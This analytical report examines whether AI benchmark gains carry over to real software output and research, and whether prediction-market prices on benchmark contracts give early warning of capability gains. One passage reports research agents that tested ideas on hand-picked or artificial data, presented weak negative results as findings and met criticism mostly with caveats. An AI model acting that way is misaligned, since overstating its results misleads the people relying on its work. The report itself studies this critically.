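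The effect shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. With every type of AI tool included, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The 180% includes work by agents that run without supervision. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%.

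Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test the product and decide that it is ready. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra reviewing. A simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

output = (0.5 × code<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5 × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

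where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Code, effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If code increases without limit, output still rises by only 26%. In such a world, a model could go from 50% to 100% on a coding benchmark with almost no effect on finished software.

The study also covered four app marketplaces. New apps generally became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that firms build for their own use, and its measures of quality are indirect. Its data on agents end in December 2025, before the latest models came out.

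More recent counts of coding activity don't settle whether AI has increased software output. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. According to the paper, these data do not show how much additional usable software people produced. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in activity when open-source projects adopted AI, and average monthly commits per project later fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Both findings can be true if developers are spreading their work over more projects, or if projects tend to slow down with age regardless of the tools used.

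### Research without a scoring program

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that is further from a benchmark. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions.

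The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults along the way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

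The results contrast with those on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark in AI Digest's survey. By the end of 2025, the best system had passed the human expert's level on that benchmark. RE-Bench gives a system a number to improve. In the case studies, the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon a failing approach, and it did both badly.

Two papers can't establish a general limit. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

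### Revenue and time horizons

Other evidence suggests that benchmark gains do carry over. The leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice what AI Digest's respondents had expected. By this measure, AI's wider effects exceeded the forecasts by more than most benchmark scores did. Customers have little reason to pay for a model with a high ARC-AGI score unless it is also useful to them.

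Revenue is still an imperfect measure of what the systems accomplish, because it also depends on prices, marketing and firms' willingness to experiment. A company might pay for tools that nearly triple its programmers' commits but release only 30% more software.

METR's time horizons have also risen, and Ho and colleagues' index of benchmark scores predicted them well. But METR's tasks are themselves a test, and they may not require the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

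Revenue, time horizons and benchmark scores have all risen over time, so a change at a known date is better evidence of a link than their shared rise. Demirer and colleagues found such a change when they looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on these developers' commits declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. This suggests that a better model quickly changed real work, though only at the stage of writing code, where AI already had a large effect.

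### Signs visible in advance

A reader can check for several warning signs before a contract settles. They come from a handful of cases, so they are reasons for caution rather than a tested formula.

A gain may not carry over if the benchmark's public tasks closely resemble its private ones, especially if a program can check the answers, because a developer can then produce practice tasks in bulk. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments and 110 private ones, and its designers deliberately made the two groups different, so a gain on it should be harder to get by practice alone.

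A rise in scores that comes mainly from old, widely copied questions deserves less weight than the same rise on recent, difficult ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones that specialists wrote under controlled conditions. If scores drop sharply on a new set of questions written in the same style, that is a reason to doubt that the next gain on the original benchmark will carry over.

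The contract's rules show whether a specialised or very expensive system can qualify. If they allow any harness and any budget, the price reflects the chance that a team will build software for this one test or spend hundreds of dollars on each problem. Also, if the model behind the last jump in the score improved little on new tests that its developer had no chance to prepare for, the next jump may not carry over to other tasks either.

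Whether a benchmark gain carries over to practical work probably depends on how much a person must still do after the model finishes. A benchmark that only checks whether code passes automated tests leaves out review, release and finding users. A higher score is likely to show up first in the number of commits, and perhaps much later, or only faintly, in software that people use.

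## Testing whether prices move before other scores do

If the price rises only on the day all the scores come out, it gives no advance warning, even when a gain on one benchmark carries over to other tests. Traders' sources of information determine whether the price can rise earlier and add information that past scores lack.

### Where traders get their information

Traders can extrapolate published scores. If the best score on a test has gone from 20% to 35% to 50% at six-month intervals, they may expect 65% next and bid up a contract that pays if the score reaches 60%. The resulting price can be accurate, and it may be more accurate than a straight-line forecast if traders fit a better curve. But a price based only on past scores cannot be more accurate than a well-fitted trend.

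Traders also follow public news of coming models, which a trend line leaves out because it uses only existing scores. In August 2026, for example, Polymarket had contracts on Astra's debut scores before OpenAI released the model. Interest-rate markets show how news can move a price. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) describes a contract on the US Federal Reserve's July 2025 rate decision. The implied chance of a cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong employment report. Such a price saves readers from following every speech, but someone who already follows the news closely may learn little from it.

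Finally, staff at an AI company can see a model's scores before anyone outside does, and if they trade, the price may move before there is any public evidence. Only this private knowledge could give early warning to even a well-informed outsider.

Time-stamped prices help to separate extrapolation, public news and private knowledge as causes of a price move. Extrapolation should produce a slow drift, and public news should produce a jump soon after an announcement. Private knowledge should produce a move that no public news explains and that a later result confirms. In a thin market, though, a single unexplained jump is poor evidence of inside knowledge.

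### Bets by people who may have known

OpenAI has fired an employee over such bets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff that the employee had used confidential OpenAI information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a model.

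Other suspicions come from trading patterns. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around events at OpenAI, including the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen new wallets staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. Some of these traders may have guessed well, since people who lose such bets attract no attention.

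The best-documented case of alleged insider trading at an AI company involves search trends rather than AI models. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly used unpublished data from Google's annual list of search trends (Fortune, 2026). According to Michigan Public (2026), he bet that a singer would top the list when most traders "assigned near-zero probability" to that outcome. If the allegations are true, the price was still badly wrong while someone who knew the answer was trading.

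The bets on OpenAI were about launches and were placed between a few hours and about a week beforehand. Launch dates matter to threshold contracts because a model must come out before the deadline to count. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) finds that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, and threshold contracts also take this form. But knowing the launch date alone doesn't tell a trader how well the model will score. None of these cases shows a trader using an unpublished benchmark result.

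### Whether insiders improve the price

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading helps people who only read the prices. If it does, that is because it makes the prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted people with inside information for the same reason.

A simple version of the standard economic model of informed trading shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, one trader in five knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event will happen, 60% of orders are to buy Yes (20% from insiders and 40% from the others). If it won't, 40% are. After seeing one purchase, an outsider should therefore raise the chance of the event to

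0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 50%.

After a sale, the same calculation gives 31%. Trading moves the estimate towards the truth on average, as Astral Codex Ten's argument requires. But anyone who offers to trade with everyone must charge 50 cents for Yes and pay only 31 cents for it, or lose money to insiders. The 19-cent spread discourages traders who aren't insiders, and insiders make no money once those traders leave.

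Evidence on how informed traders affect prices is mixed. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who found that 3.14% of Polymarket accounts brought most of the new information into prices. They identified 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, that may have used non-public information. However, *ForesightFlow* (2026) concludes from case studies that prices do not fully reflect what insiders know.

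*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that forecasting errors were larger in markets with more "toxic" order flow, which is meant to indicate informed trading. This seems to contradict Astral Codex Ten, but informed traders may seek out markets where the price is wrong. The same study found smaller errors in markets with wider spreads, and suggests that niche markets attract specialists. That would be encouraging for benchmark contracts if AI specialists trade them.

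Trading on private information may also be getting harder. Kalshi's contract on the best coding model bars anyone with material non-public information from trading, according to the terms in Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. OpenAI now has an explicit ban too. But Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and firms for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), and few had such rules. The more effective these bans become, the more prices will depend on public information.

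### What a test would measure

The test is whether a price change before a model's release improves predictions of its scores on other benchmarks. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which means that one series helps predict another even after accounting for the second series' own past. Despite the name, prices don't have to cause anything to pass the test.

Each new leading model could supply one row of data. For release *k*, let *y<sub>k</sub>* be the average amount by which the model beats the trend on every benchmark except the one with the contract. The equation to estimate is

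*y<sub>k</sub>* = *a* + *b* × *y*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *d* × gap<sub>*k*</sub> + *c* × Δ*ℓ<sub>k</sub>* + error.

Here *y*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the surprise at the previous release and gap<sub>*k*</sub> is the time between the two releases. Δ*ℓ<sub>k</sub>* is the change in the log-odds of the price, *ℓ* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), on the day before the release. Longer windows would show whether the price moved weeks earlier. The price leads if *c* is positive and forecasts for later releases, fitted only on earlier ones, are more accurate with the price than without it.

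*LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026) also converts prices to log-odds to test whether one prediction market's price leads another's. Log-odds suit this kind of analysis better than raw prices because they have no floor or ceiling. But they also magnify changes near zero, so a rise from 2 to 4 cents counts about nine times as much as one from 50 to 52. The long-shot bias and thin trading distort prices most in that range, so a researcher might exclude contracts below about 10 cents.

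A price may rise because traders expect a better model, or only because they expect a release before the deadline. The equation separates these two reasons by including the gap between releases, based on actual release dates, so *c* measures mainly the news about quality. A second version could use only release dates that companies had announced at the time, and *c* would then also measure early news of a launch reflected in the price.

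The measure of wider progress must leave out the benchmark being priced. Otherwise, a price that predicts only that benchmark will seem to predict wider progress. Suppose an index is the average of five uncorrelated tests with equal variance. Each test has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the index because it makes up a fifth of the average. A perfect forecast of one test would therefore appear to predict general capability fairly well, even though it contained no information about the other four.

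For a contract on FrontierMath Tier 4, the comparison index should probably exclude Tiers 1–3 as well as Tier 4, since Epoch corrected both answer keys in one revision. A separate index need not be hard to build. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.93 between its own capability measure and the ECI across 504 models, and adds that almost any competent measure would pass such a check. A researcher would also need the scores as they stood on each date. If Epoch revises the index in December, the revised value for June contains information that nobody had in June.

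### Few releases, many scores

A spreadsheet of daily prices and dozens of benchmarks looks like a large dataset, but most days bring no new score, and a major release changes many scores at once. Suppose there are ten leading releases a year, each with scores on 15 other benchmarks. That makes 150 scores, but if the surprises on different benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.7, they are worth only

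150 / (1 + 14 × 0.7) = 14

independent observations.

The number of releases needed depends on how much of the variance in the priced benchmark's surprises is specific to that benchmark. Suppose half is specific, half is shared with other benchmarks, and price changes capture half of the total variance. The correlation between price changes and the shared part is then √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the 5% significance level requires about 29 releases, or almost three years of data. If 80% of the variance is specific, the correlation falls to 0.32 and the test requires about 76 releases.

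Few benchmarks remain unsaturated for that long. A researcher could pool contracts on several benchmarks, but contracts open before the same release share much of the same news, so they would add less information than the same number of independent contracts. Researchers may also be tempted to try many benchmarks and time windows until one shows an effect. With 20 independent attempts and no real effect, the chance of at least one result that passes the 5% level is 64%.

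### From a price rise to a capability gain

Suppose a contract pays if a benchmark's best score reaches a set threshold by the end of the year, and its price jumps from 23 to 60 cents. The size of the wider gain that this implies depends on several assumptions. Let traders' forecast of capability on this benchmark follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points on the ECI scale, both before and after the jump. At 23 cents, their central forecast is 0.74 standard deviations below the threshold. At 60 cents, it is 0.25 above. The forecast has therefore risen by

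6 × (0.74 + 0.25) = 5.9 points, or about 6.

Some of the 6-point rise may apply only to the priced benchmark. If half the variance of surprises is specific to that benchmark, and the news behind the jump is typical, the expected rise in common capability is 3 points. At 15 points a year, that is 2.4 months of progress. If 80% of the variance is specific, the expected common rise is 1.2 points, or about one month.

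The 3 points are an average over different kinds of news. The common gain could be close to 6 points if traders learned that a company had trained a generally better model, or zero if they learned that it had built a harness for this one test. The 2.4 months is a measure of the gain's size, not of how early the warning comes. A price that jumps the night before a release can imply the same gain as one that jumps long before it.

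Nobody knows the specific share for the contracts on offer. *The Price of Intelligence* found too few overlapping scores to determine what benchmarks share beyond a single dimension of capability. After Krakauer adjusted for release date, the correlations between tests averaged 0.71, which would put the specific share at about 29% if every test were equally correlated with the common factor. However, his tests were old, and correlations seem weaker among the very best models.

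The 6-point error is also an assumption, but it can be checked against a contract on the index itself. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides the possible scores into bands.

| Highest ECI score in 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155–160 | 4% | 1.9% |
| 160–165 | 11% | 6% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
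| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180–185 | 7% | 11% |
| 185 or more | 7% | 8% |

The middle half of the April distribution runs from about 169 to 179, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points with more than eight months to go. This includes only uncertainty about general capability. If surprises specific to a single benchmark are equally large and independent, the total standard deviation is about 10 points. The next table applies both errors to the jump from 23 to 60 cents.

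| Share specific to the benchmark | Common gain, 6-point error | Common gain, 10-point error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 29% | 4.2 points (3.4 months) | 7.0 points (5.6 months) |
| 50% | 3.0 points (2.4 months) | 5.0 points (4.0 months) |
| 80% | 1.2 points (1.0 month) | 2.0 points (1.6 months) |

The same price move can therefore imply anything from one month to almost six months of progress. The price should also change as the deadline approaches, because the forecast error should shrink. If that error falls from 6 points to 4 while the central forecast stays the same, the price should drop from 23 cents to 13 without any bad news. If the price stays at 23 cents instead, the central forecast has in effect improved. A reader who wants a steady indicator should therefore track the forecast implied by the price rather than the price itself.

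The conversion can be badly misleading. Between late April and mid-May 2026, the price of the contract on OpenAI scoring 60% on FrontierMath rose from 24 to 66 cents. Assuming a 6-point error and that half the change is specific to FrontierMath, that rise implies a general gain of 3.4 points, or 2.7 months of progress. But the rise probably came from Epoch's notice of errors in the answer key, in which case it implies no general gain.

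### The closest evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether prices of contracts on AI benchmarks predict later scores on other benchmarks. The nearest work studies other kinds of market, or the reverse question of how AI releases affect prices.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines how markets and forecasters respond to AI releases. It follows bond yields, share prices and the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, building on earlier work by Andrews and Farboodi. This design can show what people learn from a release. Testing whether prices move before scores would require measuring prices before the release and then seeing how the model scored.

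*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to measuring early warning. It uses all 1.24 billion Polymarket trades from November 2022 to September 2026 and dates 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first qualifying web report. A price counts as correct if it was at least 50 cents. One day ahead, prices were correct for 56% of the geopolitical events and for all 51 scheduled central bank decisions. A week ahead, the figures were 43% and 98%.

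Model releases fall between the two groups, since they rarely have a fixed public date but companies often give hints. Results for the geopolitical events varied in a similar way, with a median price one day ahead of 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls and 32 cents for military strikes. Contracts with more trading did not appear to give earlier warning, which is mildly reassuring given how small the benchmark markets are.

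A price below 50 cents can mean that traders expect an event to happen after the contract's deadline. A week before the US strike on Iran in February 2026, the contract for a strike by the end of that month stood at 20 cents and the one for a strike by December at 75, so traders mostly expected a strike, but later. Fan and colleagues therefore combined contracts on the same question with different deadlines and separated the information about whether the event would happen from the information about when. Only about an eighth of the information concerned timing. Prices may not have predicted timing any better than spreading the probability evenly across the remaining days, since the margin of error included no improvement.

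This matters for AI because the main question about a benchmark is often when systems will reach a score, not whether they ever will. More encouragingly, almost all the timing information came from days when traders already gave the event at least an even chance of happening by the last deadline. Contracts on a test that everyone expects AI to master would usually meet that condition. It is unknown whether the result carries over from wars to benchmarks.

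Fan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour of particular traders gave extra warning. They predicted whether an event would happen within three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus the recent net purchases of new, large and skilled accounts. Adding the purchases lowered accuracy from 0.935 to 0.923, measured as the chance that a day followed by an event got a higher forecast than a day that was not. A reader therefore gains nothing from tracking these accounts as well as the price, either because the price already reflected what the traders knew or because they knew little about the next few days.

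Most evidence on whether prediction-market prices add information to other forecasts comes from economics. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices with established forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and unemployment.

| Quantity | Rival forecast | Result for Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate, about 150 days ahead | Survey of professional forecasters | Very similar error |
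| Federal funds rate, one day ahead | Interest-rate futures | Significantly better, with no misses |
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters | Significantly better |
| Core inflation and unemployment | Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters | About the same |

The researchers also see benefits in prices updating continuously and giving a whole distribution of outcomes. They warn that prices may include compensation for risk, and that contracts on extreme outcomes trade too rarely to be reliable.

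These results show that a prediction market can match professional forecasters and sometimes beat them. But Kalshi's economic markets operate under far better conditions than markets on AI benchmarks. Professional trading firms help keep them liquid, volume for one Federal Reserve meeting came close to 100 million, and the rules and announcement dates are well known. The comparison also measures only how well a contract predicts its own outcome. A similar test for AI would compare a FrontierMath contract with a FrontierMath trend line, and even a good result would not show whether the price predicts coding scores.

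### Trends, panels and contracts on an index

A trend line is the easiest forecast to produce for comparison with market prices. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the capability scores of the best models and found that the same method would have slightly underestimated progress if applied in September 2024. A trend line cannot anticipate a change of pace, so a price that reflects recent news could do better when one occurs. Reasonable trend lines can also differ. In Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey, respondents who extrapolated past progress on RE-Bench reached different forecasts, apparently because they used different data.

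Expert panels can use unpublished judgement as well as data, but most update slowly. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, claims in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and market odds were in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, so this one case is weak evidence that they are better than the market. Superforecasters have also been much less accurate on AI scores.

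AI forecasters are a newer alternative, but they may not be independent of the market. Good Judgment cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A panel of AI forecasters that had seen the prices in this way would add little information to them.

Contracts written directly on an index avoid the hardest step in the inference, which is guessing how much of the news is specific to one test. The Manifold contract on the ECI can be compared with a trend. The best score was 154 in mid-December 2025, and adding 15 points for the year gives about 169. The traders' median forecast was about 172 in March and 174 in April, so they expected faster progress than the trend. The rise between the two months equals about a month and a half of progress at the trend rate. The April median will have been closer than the trend if the final score is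 above about 171.5. That will be a single result, but a similar contract every quarter would build a record.

The contract has its own weaknesses. It runs on play money, and only 28 people appear to have traded it by April. If Epoch changes its method, the contract follows the latest official scores, but whoever settles it may adjust those scores or declare the result ambiguous.

Asterisk counts about $25 million of trading on AI questions at the real-money platforms, but those traders are betting on which companies will have the best models, not on how good the models will be. Kalshi has a contract called "AI capability growth", but according to Solflare's *AI capability growth this year?*, it pays on a rating from Arena. Early in 2026, traders saw a 79% chance of a rating of at least 1,550 by the end of the year and a 43% chance of at least 1,600. Arena's ratings have no fixed scale, so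 these prices can't be converted into months of progress as the ECI prices can.

In the version of the contract that ended in July, very low prices also fail to distinguish unlikely results from nearly impossible ones. Prediction Hunt's *AI capability growth before July?* lists the same quotes, 1 cent to sell and 2 cents to buy, for ratings of 1,575 and 1,700. The higher rating should be much less likely, since a 125-point lead under Arena's formula means winning about two-thirds of votes, but prices can't fall below 1 cent to reflect the difference.

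A contract on METR's time horizon would relate more closely to practical work than one on a test score, and its scale is easy to understand. But the outcome of a contract on a 40-hour horizon might depend on whether METR had added long enough tasks by the deadline, so its price would partly reflect expectations about METR's own work.
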